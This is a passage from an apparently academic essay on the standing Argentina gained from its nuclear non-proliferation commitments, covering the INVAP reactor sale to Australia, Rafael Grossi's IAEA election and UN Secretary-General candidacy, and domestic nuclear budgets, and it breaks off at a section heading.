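In September 1997 the Australian government announced a 20-megawatt replacement for HIFAR, then the country's only research reactor, which first ran in 1958 at Lucas Heights, in southern Sydney. The replacement was to cost 286.4 million Australian dollars, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Executive Summary with Recommendations*. The buyer was the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), the public body that runs the site. A Senate committee later investigated the purchase and took evidence from ANSTO, INVAP and two of the losing bidders. The Parliament of Australia's *The Tendering Process* gives the committee's account of the choice almost step by step.

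Eight companies responded when ANSTO advertised in mid-1998. Hitachi decided to support General Atomics, an American firm, and Skoda of the Czech Republic withdrew. ANSTO then examined the remaining candidates' finances, management and experience with research reactors. It turned down General Atomics and another American company, Raytheon, even though the United States was a close ally of Australia and had an impeccable record on safeguards. In December 1998 it approved INVAP, AECL of Canada, Siemens of Germany and Technicatome of France.

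In April 1999 ANSTO and government staff visited eight reactors in six countries that the four companies had built or were building. They went to INVAP's reactor in Egypt but to none in Argentina. ANSTO opened the formal bids on 3 January 2000. Each bid came in two envelopes, one for the technical and contractual proposal and one for the price, so that most assessors would judge the design without knowing its cost, as Harris (1999) of ANSTO explained.

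Nine working groups assessed the bids. Six covered the reactor, its buildings and its operation, and the others covered safety and licensing, commercial terms, and price. Each group scored every bid on each feature, adjusted the scores for the risk that the bidder would fail to deliver, and weighted them by how important it judged the feature to be. ANSTO also ran its own computer models of the reactor core to check the performance each bidder promised. After up to six days of meetings with each company and a revised set of prices, a management group spent 2 to 4 May comparing the bids. The minister announced on 6 June 2000 that INVAP had won, in partnership with two Australian companies.

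The losing bidders accepted that ANSTO had run the process competently but disliked the result. Technicatome's project manager, Jean-Luc Minguet, said his company had lost because of "a lack of theoretical performance". He thought ANSTO had trusted calculations over experience, because INVAP had never built neutron guides, the channels that carry neutrons from the reactor to scientists' instruments. INVAP admitted that its Egyptian reactor had none, but said it had hired specialists for the guides, including a Russian physics institute and a Hungarian manufacturer.

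The Parliament of Australia's *The Contract* records that Siemens doubted any company could meet every requirement within ANSTO's budget without a large subsidy. ANSTO answered that all four bidders, including Siemens, had done so by the end. This weakens the idea that INVAP won simply because it was much cheaper, although the prices remain secret. Neither losing company complained that ANSTO had favoured Argentina for political reasons, though each would have had a strong incentive to complain if it had seen signs of this.

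INVAP's chief weakness was its short record. The minister praised it for building five reactors abroad. Tony Wood, a retired ANSTO engineer, objected that only one was of the relevant size and that it had not been running for long. He said the choice might be good but was risky. ANSTO told the senators that CNEA had been the main contractor for Peru's larger reactor and INVAP a subcontractor, so the minister's count was generous. Much of INVAP's case therefore rested on its reactor in Egypt. An engineer from Australia's radiation regulator had visited that reactor and thought it well designed and well built, and an IAEA official said that two reports by the agency's experts were very positive overall.

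### Whether treaty membership counted

In the published record, ANSTO never describes treaty membership as an entry condition or a factor in the scoring. The table shows where it might have been considered.

| Stage | What ANSTO examined | Treaties or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-qualification, 1998 | Finances, management, technical skill and experience with research reactors | Not mentioned |
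| Background checks | Press reports, and inquiries through the IAEA and diplomats | Could have come up; the findings are unpublished |
| Scoring, early 2000 | Performance, safety and licensing, commercial terms, price | Not mentioned; the weightings are secret |
| Final comparison, May 2000 | Strengths and weaknesses of each bid as a whole | Not mentioned |
| Contract, July 2000 | Price, performance and licensing duties | Relevant to a fallback plan for spent fuel |

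This record has a large gap because ANSTO refused to give the committee the request for tender, which set out ANSTO's requirements in full. The minister offered senators only a confidential look at the document, which could contain a clause on non-proliferation. In public, ANSTO came closest to crediting Argentina's standing when it said that Argentina, like Australia, based its nuclear regulation on IAEA guidelines, but that remark concerned safety.

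ANSTO might also have seen no need to write such a condition down, because by 1998 every country with a company in the competition belonged to the NPT and a membership test would have excluded nobody.

Opponents of the Australian reactor cited Argentina's proliferation record against INVAP. They told the senators that INVAP had agreed to replace the core of Iran's research reactor and had made deals to build reactors in Iran and Zimbabwe. The committee could not establish whether these allegations were true and said that they continued to concern it. Part of the opponents' criticism was about the Iranian reactor's conversion to low-enriched fuel, which the IAEA had assisted. If Argentina had also delivered the shipment it stopped in 1992, they would have had a much stronger case, and ANSTO's inquiries through diplomatic channels might have gone badly. This is the most plausible way that losing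 the Iranian order helped INVAP in Australia, though no Australian official is on record crediting Argentina for the cancellation.

### The nuclear agreement and the spent fuel

Australia and Argentina negotiated a nuclear cooperation agreement only after ANSTO had signed the reactor contract on 13 July 2000. The foreign minister initialled the agreement in March 2001, and the government put it before Parliament that August. At the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' hearing on *Treaties tabled on 7 and 21 August 2001* (2001), Bill Paterson, a senior foreign ministry official, said the agreement would give the commercial arrangement suitable backing from both governments and praised Argentina's prominent role in non-proliferation. He spoke after the sale, so his praise cannot show why ANSTO chose INVAP.

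The Parliament of Australia's *Agreement between Australia and the Argentine Republic concerning Cooperation in Peaceful Uses* (2001) contains the government's case for the agreement. Australian policy required a treaty only for nuclear material leaving Australia, which buying a reactor did not in itself involve. Argentina's 1992 export rules were stricter, and if they still applied in 2000, INVAP needed the agreement before it could ship the reactor.

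Spent fuel was the one matter on which Argentina's commitments had a direct legal effect. ANSTO planned to send its used fuel to France for reprocessing. If the French plant became unavailable, the contract could oblige INVAP to arrange treatment, and under the agreement Argentina's government promised to make this possible. Australia would take back the waste. Paterson explained to the committee that Australia, as a member of the NPT and of a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the South Pacific, could supply nuclear material only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards. It could not lawfully have sent spent fuel to Argentina in 1990, before Argentina accepted such safeguards. INVAP might have found another country to treat the fuel, but without Argentina's commitments Australia would have found INVAP's offer harder to accept.

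The agreement bars any military use of the material, equipment and technology it covers, explicitly including naval propulsion, which the four-party safeguards agreement of 1991 allows. Argentina must also ask Australia before reprocessing Australian material, enriching it to 20 per cent or more, or sending it to a third country. In return, Australian companies could sell uranium to Argentina, which was importing about 120 tonnes a year at the time.

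### Opposition in Australia

Most of the opposition was to the reactor itself, whoever built it. Green (1999), in *Lucas Heights EIS released*, counted 935 public submissions on the draft environmental study, about 98 per cent of them hostile. He was writing for a newspaper that campaigned against the project, and people who make submissions are rarely typical, but local resistance was certainly strong. Green (2000), in *Lucas Heights reactor contract signed*, reported that the mayor of Sutherland Shire, the district around Lucas Heights, called the design a "bargain basement reactor" when ANSTO signed the contract.

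The Senate committee concluded that the government had made no compelling case for a new reactor and should hold an independent public review before going further. According to Green (2001), in *Senate inquiry opposes Lucas Heights reactor plan*, Labor and Democrat senators formed the majority, while senators from the governing parties dissented and supported the project. An earlier parliamentary committee had been more favourable, judging that the risks to the public would be as low as technically possible if ANSTO kept its environmental commitments, as the Parliament of Australia recorded.

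Australia's foreign ministry told the Senate committee that the country had an influential voice on non-proliferation partly because of its nuclear expertise, and that it needed a modern research reactor to keep that expertise. The senators called the connection tenuous and noted that Australia had recently played a leading part in disarmament with only an old, small reactor. Some Australian officials evidently believed that operating research reactors brought diplomatic standing, much as some Argentines believed that building them did.

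Sutherland Shire Council argued that the fallback plan for spent fuel would breach Argentina's constitution, which forbids bringing radioactive waste into the country. Argentina's government and its nuclear regulator replied that spent fuel does not count as waste if it can still be reprocessed. Costa Rica's foreign ministry and a Chilean municipality worried about accidents at sea. The Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Four nuclear safeguards treaties tabled in August 2001* (2002) left the constitutional question to Argentine courts, described Argentina as a party in good standing with the NPT, and recommended the agreement. Greenpeace then asked a court to review the construction licence and lost in September 2002, according to a headline on INVAP's website.

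### OPAL in operation

ANSTO set strict terms for INVAP. It agreed a fixed price, which Ordóñez puts at about 200 million US dollars, and paid in stages as INVAP completed measured portions of the work. INVAP had to provide security worth 10 per cent of the contract until the reactor passed its performance tests, and 5 per cent for two years afterwards while ANSTO monitored its reliability. If INVAP's mistakes delayed the reactor's licence, the company had to correct them and pay damages.

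The reactor, which ANSTO named OPAL, runs on low-enriched uranium and first reached full power on 3 November 2006. In 1999 ANSTO had expected to finish commissioning during 2005, so INVAP's later claim that it delivered on time is slightly overstated. In July 2007 ANSTO shut OPAL down after finding that some fuel plates had come loose. The reactor stayed shut until May 2008, when INVAP announced that it was running again.

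The ten-month shutdown partly bore out those who had called INVAP a risky choice, but it did not ruin the company's reputation, since INVAP came first in the Dutch tender for PALLAS the following year. If INVAP had owed its Australian contract to political favour, it would probably have found it harder to win over an unconnected buyer so soon after the shutdown.

### A licence to compete, and its price

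Australia seems to have chosen INVAP through a competition that the company had permission to enter. ANSTO compared INVAP's design with three others, held the company to a fixed price and demanded security against failure. If Australia had wanted to reward Argentina, it could have negotiated with INVAP alone or offered softer terms, but there is no sign that it considered either. It could still have favoured INVAP in the secret weightings or through a conversation between diplomats. But the losing companies, which had looked hard for an explanation, attributed their defeat to ANSTO's faith in calculations.

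Even the idea of a licence rests partly on inference, because the Australian government never had to decide whether to buy from an Argentina outside the NPT. The legal bar on sending spent fuel there is the firmest evidence that Argentina's commitments mattered. They may also have helped INVAP recruit its Russian, Hungarian, German and French specialists, although neutron guides are not especially sensitive technology and those partners might have worked with it anyway.

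The cost is clearer in the Iranian case. Argentina gave up an order reported at 18 million dollars and paid 5.5 million in compensation. Together these come to less than an eighth of the price of OPAL, which makes the exchange look favourable in hindsight, but Menem's government could not have known that when it gave up the signed contract in 1992. ANSTO approved INVAP as a bidder more than six years later, and nobody had promised Argentina a better customer in exchange. Egypt signed its contract seven months after the Iranian shipment stopped, but there is no evidence that the United States arranged this or that the two decisions were connected.

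The export rules probably cost Argentina more than the cancelled Iranian contract did. They ruled out nearly all foreign sales of enrichment, conversion, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, which Argentina had spent years learning to build at home. The wealthy countries that later bought INVAP's reactors had little need for Argentine fuel-cycle plants. The most likely customers were governments like Iran's, which had few other suppliers and might have paid well.

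## Rafael Grossi's election to the IAEA and his candidacy for UN Secretary-General

An election to an international post tests a country's standing more directly than a reactor sale does, because governments vote on a candidate whom another government has nominated. Australia could choose INVAP's reactor on its merits without thinking highly of Argentina. Argentina has nominated Rafael Grossi for two such posts. He was elected to lead the IAEA in October 2019, but his candidacy for Secretary-General of the United Nations was going badly by the end of November 2026.

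### How the Board chooses a Director General

The Director General heads the IAEA's staff, who inspect nuclear material, advise on safety and help countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Governments nominate the candidates. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, appoints one for four years by a two-thirds majority, and the General Conference of all the members (171 in 2019) must approve the appointment. The Board may first hold non-binding straw polls to give governments an idea of each candidate's support (IAEA, 2019).

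No country has a veto on the Board, so a candidate can win against the wishes of a great power. But the candidate needs votes from several regions, and any twelve governments that keep voting against a candidate can block their election.

### The contest of October 2019

Yukiya Amano of Japan, the previous Director General, died on 18 July 2019 during his third term. The Board agreed a procedure for replacing him on 1 August, and Argentina nominated Grossi the next day. He had three rivals. Cornel Feruta of Romania had been Amano's chief aide and was running the agency in the meantime. Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso headed the organisation that prepares for a ban on nuclear tests, and Marta Žiaková headed Slovakia's nuclear regulator.

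| Vote in October 2019 | Grossi | Feruta | Zerbo | Žiaková |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First straw poll, 10 October | 15 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Second straw poll | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
| First formal ballot, 21 October | 15 | 14 | 5 | – |
| Second formal ballot, same day | 16 | 17 | – | – |
| Third formal ballot, 28 October | 20 | 14 | – | – |
| Fourth formal ballot, 29 October | 24 | 10 | – | – |

Žiaková withdrew after the first straw poll, and the only change in the IAEA's second one was an extra vote for Zerbo. When Zerbo dropped out after the first formal ballot, Feruta gained three votes and Grossi only one, so the IAEA announced a narrow lead for Feruta, the Romanian candidate. Both camps spent the following week lobbying. By the IAEA's count, Grossi was six votes ahead on 28 October. He won on 29 October with 24 votes, one more than the threshold, which one government's abstention had lowered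 to 23. The Board appointed him by acclamation on 30 October, and he took office on 3 December.

Grossi's support rose from 16 votes on 21 October to 24 on the 29th, by which time at least seven governments that had preferred Feruta no longer did. Argentina's nuclear record did not change between those dates, and the governments already knew about the treaties of the 1990s, so the treaties do not explain the shift.

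Argentina worked hard for those votes. According to El Cronista, President Macri received Grossi to confirm the government's full backing, and one section of the foreign ministry assigned its entire staff to the campaign. The Argentine Foreign Ministry (2019) announced that the foreign minister, Jorge Faurie, planned to hold more than 25 meetings with ministers from other countries at the IAEA's September conference, partly to argue for Grossi.

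### What governments said about their choice

The Board votes in secret, so nobody can match votes to reasons, but some governments let their preference be known. Reuters' *Argentina's Grossi takes lead in race to head U.N. atomic watchdog* (2019) named Brazil and the United States as supporters of Grossi, citing diplomats, though Washington would not comment publicly. However, Rick Perry, the US energy secretary, had said in Vienna that Grossi was a good fit for the job, according to Tirone (2019), in *Argentina's Grossi Wins Top Job at International Atomic Watchdog*. The Buenos Aires Times' *Rafael Grossi* (2019) reported that the Americans considered him the "perfect candidate" and that French support was likely.

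This praise was for Grossi personally, as was most of what other diplomats told reporters. Reuters found that they saw little difference between Grossi and Feruta on policy but a good deal in style, since Feruta promised continuity and Grossi wanted the agency to speak up more. Webb and Kimball (2019), in *Argentine Selected to Lead IAEA*, add that Grossi was the only one of the four candidates to call for reform of the agency's bureaucracy. One diplomat quoted by Space War expected him to "shake things up a little more" and praised his work ethic. Norman (2019) emphasized Iran in the headline *U.N. Atomic Agency Picks New Leader Who Seeks to Strictly Monitor Iran*, and a firm line on Iran probably appealed to the Trump administration, which had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. But Feruta also promised to keep up inspections, so policy on Iran cannot explain much of the difference between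 them.

Argentina's government tied Grossi's IAEA candidacy to the country's nuclear history. In the Argentine Foreign Ministry's *Faurie* (2019), the minister attributes the country's prestige to its long tradition of peaceful nuclear energy. An embassy notice from the ministry listed the reactors sold to Algeria, Peru, Egypt and Australia. Half of those sales date from before 1990, when Argentina still refused full inspection, but the notice did not distinguish them from the later ones. At the September conference, Argentina also argued that it was Latin America's turn.

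After the vote, Casa Rosada's *Ambassador Rafael Grossi chosen as new Director General*, a statement from the presidency, described the result as recognition of Latin America and the Caribbean. The foreign ministry's version, quoted in La Voz de San Justo's *Un argentino presidirá la OIEA*, said the recognition was for the region's contribution to peace as a zone free of nuclear weapons. This comes closest to saying that the post rewarded restraint, but it came from Grossi's own government and credited a zone that Argentina had been among the last in the region to join fully. Diego Hurtado, a former head of Argentina's nuclear regulator, read the result differently, telling El Cronista that the Board had recognised the strength of the nuclear industry.

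Brazil's support is better evidence. Tirone describes a South American bloc led by Brazil, and according to a briefing held by Brazil's Senado Federal, Grossi won with the country's "decided" support. The Director General oversees the inspectors who check both countries, and a Brazilian government that suspected Argentina of hiding something would hardly have wanted an Argentine in that job. Without the commitments of 1990 and 1991, Brazil would have had much more reason for suspicion. Brazil supported Grossi again in 2023 under a different president, which suggests that its support depended on more than friendship between two governments. Still, the two countries had been drawing closer since 1980, and nobody knows how many other votes Brazil brought with it.

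Grossi's reappointment in 2023 adds little evidence that Argentina was rewarded for nuclear restraint. The Board approved his second term by acclamation, with no other candidate, and the General Conference confirmed it that September, according to O Mundo Diplomático (2023). The agency seldom changes its leader, since Sigvard Eklund stayed for twenty years and Hans Blix for sixteen, and the Board had given Amano two further terms. The lack of a challenger shows that no large group of governments had turned against Grossi by then, despite the war in Ukraine and the dispute with Iran, but an incumbent from almost any country might also have been reappointed unopposed.

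### A diplomat's career inside the treaties

According to Al Majalla's *Rafael Grossi*, Grossi joined Argentina's foreign service in 1985 and earned a doctorate in Geneva in 1997. He worked at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, then at the IAEA, where he was Amano's chief of cabinet and later assistant director general for policy. In 2013 he became Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. While there, he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and governments chose him to preside over the 2020 NPT review conference.

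Argentina's decisions to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the NPT made several of these jobs possible. A diplomat from a country outside the group could not have chaired it, and NPT members would not have picked a president from a state that rejected the treaty. If Argentina had stayed out of both, Grossi would have spent the 1990s defending its refusal and entered the 2019 IAEA election without two of his best credentials.

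But only one of Argentina's hundreds of diplomats reached the top of the IAEA. Grossi learned how the agency works and met the people who run it while serving on Amano's staff. That experience was a personal achievement rather than a product of Argentina's treaties, and an Argentine without it would have had a much weaker case against Feruta. Luck also played a part. La Nación's *Energía atómica. Un argentino dirigirá la agencia internacional más importante del mundo* reports that people already spoke of Grossi as Amano's successor in 2016. At that time the government was concentrating on foreign minister Susana Malcorra's unsuccessful bid to lead the UN.

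One episode suggests that Grossi's country mattered too. Once he looked likely to win the IAEA election, Argentina discussed replacing him as president of the NPT conference with Gustavo Zlauvinen, another of its senior diplomats, according to Webb and Kimball. Zlauvinen did preside when the delayed conference met in 2022. Other governments were evidently willing to let Argentina keep the presidency after Grossi moved on, which is hard to imagine in 1985.

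### The six Directors General

If the Board rewards restraint, its earlier choices should have favored countries that had turned away from nuclear weapons. The IAEA lists only six heads since it was founded in 1957.

| Director General | In office | Country | The country's nuclear history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling Cole | 1957–1961 | United States | Had nuclear weapons from 1945 |
| Sigvard Eklund | 1961–1981 | Sweden | Researched a bomb after 1945 and still had the option open in 1961; joined the NPT in 1970 |
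| Hans Blix | 1981–1997 | Sweden | As above, but had renounced weapons by the time he was chosen |
| Mohamed ElBaradei | 1997–2009 | Egypt | Took some interest in weapons in the 1960s; joined the NPT in 1981 |
| Yukiya Amano | 2009–2019 | Japan | Small wartime projects; officials studied the question again in the late 1960s; joined the NPT in 1976 |
| Rafael Grossi | From 2019 | Argentina | Refused full inspection until the 1990s; joined the NPT in 1995 |

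Four of the IAEA's six directors general came from countries that had considered building a bomb, or been suspected of it, and had since accepted binding limits. This fits the idea that the post rewards nuclear restraint, but the count depends on generous definitions. Egypt never got far, and Japan's post-war studies fell far short of a weapons programme. Eklund's appointment is harder to reconcile with the idea, because the Board put him in charge of the inspectors while his own country, Sweden, was still deciding whether to build a weapon.

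Even if all four count, they are very weak evidence that the Board rewards restraint. If half of all serious candidates came from countries with this kind of past and the Board ignored it, four or more of the six winners would still come from such countries about one time in three (22 chances in 64). Half is a reasonable guess, since countries with enough nuclear expertise to produce a credible candidate have often considered nuclear weapons at some stage.

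The losing candidates are better evidence of whether the Board rewards nuclear restraint. In 2009 Amano of Japan defeated Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them all. In 2019 the losing finalist, Feruta, came from Romania, which had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium under Nicolae Ceaușescu and reported this to the IAEA itself after his fall. If the Board had wanted to honour a reformed country that year, it could have chosen either Feruta or Grossi.

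All four countries that nominated candidates in 2019 belonged to the NPT, as did all but a handful of other states, so membership did not distinguish the candidates either. As in the Australian tender, Argentina probably had to be in the treaties to be considered, but this gave it no advantage over its rivals.

### Esteem and contacts without control

The IAEA's statute forbids the Director General from seeking or accepting instructions from any government, and makes the post answerable to the Board. Grossi swore an oath to act without interference from any state, according to La Voz de San Justo's *El argentino Rafael Grossi asumió al frente del Organismo Internacional*. On the day he won the election, he told reporters that he would be "absolutely independent and impermeable to pressure," according to The Jerusalem Post.

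Grossi's election gave Argentina no say over the agency. He cannot steer a reactor contract to INVAP or excuse an Argentine plant from inspection. He also has to promote the Additional Protocol, which Argentina had not signed when he took office.

Argentina gains esteem from having the first Latin American Director General, and it has easier access to Grossi because most of its nuclear officials already know him. Brazil seems to have much the same access without having supplied the Director General. According to the Brazilian Senate's briefing, Brazil has an open relationship with Grossi, and he often consults it on the most important subjects.

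The post also draws Argentina into other countries' disputes, which might have made it uncomfortable for a country that wanted only quiet prestige. In June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iranian officials accused Grossi of having prepared the way for the attack with his reports. Threats followed, and Perfil's *Rafael Grossi cayó al cuarto lugar en la carrera por la ONU* reports that Argentina's government condemned them and demanded an end to them.

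### Ten straw polls in New York

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General in November 2025. The foreign ministry cited his diplomatic career and his reputation in nuclear safety, dialogue and crisis management, according to El Cronista. António Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026.

The 15-member Security Council recommends one candidate for Secretary-General, whom the General Assembly then appoints. The recommendation needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. In the Council's straw polls, each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The results become public through leaks. In some rounds the permanent members use ballots of a different colour, which shows how many of them object to a candidate but not which ones.

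Grossi started in the middle of the field. He came third with seven votes in the second poll, on 21 August (El Día, *Rafael Grossi obtuvo siete votos y terminó en el tercer lugar*, 2026). He lost ground in the third, which Idiart called a "bad day" for him (*Nueva votación para la ONU*, 2026). By the sixth, on 16 October, two permanent members opposed him (Aristegui Noticias, *Macky Sall se retira de la carrera por la ONU*, 2026).

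The seventh poll, on 30 October, was his best. He came second to Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica, with nine votes in favour, four against and two with no opinion, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Idiart (2026) reported in *Qué reveló la séptima votación por la ONU y cómo quedó posicionado* that his camp was delighted. A candidate needs nine votes, but the Council had gone back to plain ballots for that round because a new candidate had entered, so the result did not show whether any vote against him came from a permanent member with a veto.

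Colours returned for the ninth poll, on 20 November. Grossi had eight votes in favour and six against, and three of those against came from permanent members. Goldberg (2026), in *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, had counted him among only three real contenders before that vote. Ten days later he was fourth. Enikos (2026) published the full results of the tenth poll. The figures in brackets are the permanent members' share of each total:

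| Candidate | Country | In favour (permanent members) | Against (permanent members) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Costa Rica | 11 (3) | 4 (2) |
| Lana Nusseibeh | United Arab Emirates | 8 (2) | 5 (1) |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | Guyana | 8 (3) | 7 (2) |
| Rafael Grossi | Argentina | 7 (2) | 8 (3) |
| Feridun Sinirlioğlu | Türkiye | 4 (1) | 11 (4) |
| Olara Otunnu | Uganda | 4 (0) | 11 (5) |
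| María Fernanda Espinosa | Ecuador | 3 (1) | 11 (4) |
| Ivonne A-Baki | Ecuador | 1 (0) | 13 (4) |

The permanent members split two to three on Grossi on both 20 and 30 November, as Perfil points out, so the vote he lost between the two polls came from the ten elected members. Six of them encouraged him and three discouraged him in the first poll, and they split five to five in the second. The veto is his most serious obstacle, but even if every permanent member that objects to him abstained, he would still have too few votes.

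The Council had not voted again by early December. Liberia took over the presidency on 1 December, and its ambassador promised to consult all the members but gave no date for an eleventh poll, allAfrica reported. Espinosa withdrew the same day. *Ecuador's Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground*, an agency report in The Straits Times, cited two diplomats who said Nusseibeh seemed close to winning. The National's *UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader* (2026) described the race as increasingly between her and Grynspan. Europa Press' *Guterres pide que la elección de su sucesor termine lo antes posible* still counted Grossi as one of three favourites on 2 December, which looks generous given these numbers. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, has raised the possibility of a caretaker if the Council cannot agree.

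### Who opposes him, and why

Perfil reports that observers believe Washington backs Grossi and rejects Grynspan, though nobody has confirmed it. The Washington Post, as cited in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación's *Rebeca Grynspan enfrenta resistencia de potencias en su carrera*, reports that most people regard Nusseibeh as America's favourite. The two reports are compatible, since a member can encourage several candidates. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has declined to name a favourite, saying that American support would make that person lose.

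If the United States did encourage Grossi on 30 November, then exactly one of Britain, China, France and Russia also did, and the other three opposed him. Those three must have included at least one of Britain and France and at least one of Russia and China, so a single dispute would not easily explain their opposition. If the United States opposed him, the other two opponents could have been Britain and France, or Russia and China.

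Grossi's work has given several governments reason to complain. Russia has defended Iran in its dispute with the IAEA and may hold the agency's reports against him. Russian troops have occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station since 2022, and Grossi has visited it repeatedly and kept inspectors there. To do this he had to negotiate with Moscow, which could annoy some of Ukraine's friends, while treating the plant as Ukrainian, which could annoy Russia. An IAEA chief who does the job properly will sometimes disappoint powerful governments, and this is more likely because the statute requires the chief to be independent.

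All of this is conjecture, because the objectors have not explained themselves and some reasons for voting against Grossi have nothing to do with nuclear matters. No woman has ever led the UN, and three women are now ahead of him. According to Perfil, China would like a woman to get the job and is thought to favour Rodrigues-Birkett. Many governments also consider it Latin America's turn, as Argentina argued in Vienna. That argument helps Grossi less in this race because the region has other candidates, and more than two dozen of its former foreign ministers have signed a letter supporting Grynspan.

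Argentina gave up nothing further and broke no promise between the vote that made Grossi head of the IAEA and the one that left him fourth in New York. In Vienna he needed two-thirds of a board without vetoes, while in New York he needs the consent of five governments that disagree about Ukraine, Iran and the UN itself. In Larson and Shevchenko's theory, status depends on acknowledgement from powers like these, and they can withhold it for reasons of their own.

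## Budgets, plans and opinion at home: whether the standing satisfied national ambition

Whether reactor exports and the IAEA post satisfied the ambition behind Argentina's nuclear programme can be judged only indirectly, from what Argentines did at home after 1995. If that ambition was satisfied, governments of different parties should have funded the programme fairly steadily, no influential politician or officer should have called for reopening the weapons option, and physicists and engineers should have stayed in their jobs. Argentina's position on weapons has been steady, but its governments have repeatedly expanded and cut the programme, and CNEA is now losing staff.

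### CNEA's budget since the treaties

Menem's government shrank the nuclear programme in the same years that it accepted the treaties. In 1994 it transferred the power stations from CNEA to a new state company, Nucleoeléctrica Argentina, which it intended to privatise. In April 2026, 94 heads of CNEA sections signed a protest, the *Nota de Jefes y Jefas de la CNEA a las Autoridades*, which the staff unions APCNEAN, ATCNEA, ATE CNEA and UPCN sent to the government. They wrote that the 1990s had left a gap of a generation among the staff, and that many sections now struggle to pass on what they know. Merke, in *Argentina in a Changing Nuclear Order*, adds that the foreign policy of those years alienated the armed forces and the nuclear research agencies. The people who had built the programme had little reason to feel that restraint had brought them something better.

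Néstor Kirchner's government relaunched the nuclear programme in 2006, partly because of an energy shortage two years earlier. Merke describes a country that accepted the international rules in the 1990s and resumed building ten years later, under inspection. Congress declared the nuclear industry a matter of national interest in 2009. Atucha II first sustained a chain reaction in June 2014, 33 years after work on it began. The government wanted nuclear power to supply 15 to 18 per cent of the country's electricity, up from about 10. It agreed with China on a fourth and a fifth power station and with Russia on a sixth.

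Argentina has built none of those three. In February 2022 it signed a later agreement with China for a 1,200-megawatt station, Atucha III, but President Javier Milei's government stopped it, according to Río Negro's *El plan nuclear que no fue, los planes de privatización*. The three older stations supply about 8 per cent of Argentina's electricity.

CEPA, a Buenos Aires research centre that opposes Milei's government, indexes CNEA's inflation-adjusted budget for each year since 2007 in *Situación del sector nuclear* (2026). The table compares the index in the last year of each presidency with its level in the last year of the one before, and ends with the current year.

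| Period | President | Change in CNEA's budget | Change in CNEA's wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to 2015 | Cristina Fernández de Kirchner | +145% | +58% |
| 2015 to 2019 | Mauricio Macri | −28% | −23% |
| 2019 to 2023 | Alberto Fernández | +25% | +18% |
| 2023 to 2026 | Javier Milei | −45% | −43% |

The budget changed direction with every change of governing coalition. Presidents who favoured state industry raised it and those who wanted a smaller state cut it, as Solingen's theory predicts. If the country as a whole had been content with its civilian standing, the budget should have depended less on who won the last election.

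Some of the swings have other causes. The index starts in a lean year, which makes the growth up to 2015 look larger, and the budget rises and falls as construction projects begin and end. The latest fall also started before Milei took office, with a 13 per cent drop between 2022 and 2023. Estimates of his cuts vary. C5N's *Trabajadores de CNEA realizaron una caravana en contra del ajuste* gives a figure of 49.7 per cent over three years from the research group EPC, while Swissinfo's *الأرجنتين تعتزم بناء مفاعل نووي جديد* cites a calculation of 58 per cent by the fact-checking site Chequeado. Even after these cuts, CEPA's own index, in a report subtitled "planned dismantling", puts this year's budget about a fifth above its 2007 level. The wage bill has fallen further, to 18 per cent below its 2007 level.

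### RA-10 and CAREM

The RA-10, a 30-megawatt research reactor at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, is the best evidence of steady support. CNEA started the project in June 2010 under Fernández de Kirchner, builders began the civil works in 2016 under Macri, and work continued under Alberto Fernández and Milei. INVAP is the main contractor. RA-10 will replace a reactor that has run since 1967, and CNEA expects it to make about 20 per cent of the molybdenum-99 that the world's hospitals need, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina aims for 2027 launch of RA-10 multipurpose reactor* (2026).

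Even this project nearly stalled. Work advanced by only 1 per cent a month in 2024, which could have delayed the opening until 2030, according to iProfesional's *Argentina busca convertir 70 años de desarrollo nuclear en negocio exportador*. CNEA renegotiated its contracts with INVAP and other suppliers, and the pace doubled after February 2025. In September 2026 officials planned to begin commissioning the reactor before the end of the year, once the nuclear regulator granted a licence, and to start operating it in 2027. World Nuclear News reported that the reactor was 96 per cent complete, while iProfesional put the figure at 90 per cent. The cost has probably risen. ABC Color's *Argentina mantiene financiación de proyectos nucleares, confirma la canciller Mondino* (2024) put the total at about US$390 million, and iProfesional now puts the state's share alone at US$600 million, though the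 two figures may not cover the same work.

CAREM, a small Argentine-designed power reactor, has fared much worse. It would supply about 25 megawatts of electricity from a site beside the Atucha power stations, and in 2016 its builders expected it to cost about US$445 million. Diana Mondino, Milei's first foreign minister, praised it at the IAEA in September 2024 as entirely Argentine in design and construction, and told the news agency EFE that Argentina had never abandoned such projects. A year later unions and experts warned that work had stopped, and the government denied it, as Infobae's *Argentina adhirió al programa de Estados Unidos para promover los reactores nucleares* (2025) reported. By early 2026 the denial no longer looked credible. Letra P's *Javier Milei y la energía nuclear* described the project as halted, and a union delegate said the work had been 80 per cent complete.

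In July 2026 the government announced a different small reactor for the Atucha site, the 300-megawatt ACR-300. Meitner Energy, a company with American and Argentine capital that holds the rights to INVAP's design, would invest US$1.2 billion, and Milei called it the first reactor funded entirely with private money. Opposition deputies responded with a draft motion, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de Resolución*, condemning the announcement as a regressive change in nuclear policy. The two sides disagree about who should own and pay for the technology, but neither doubts that Argentina should design reactors.

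### Why staff are leaving CNEA

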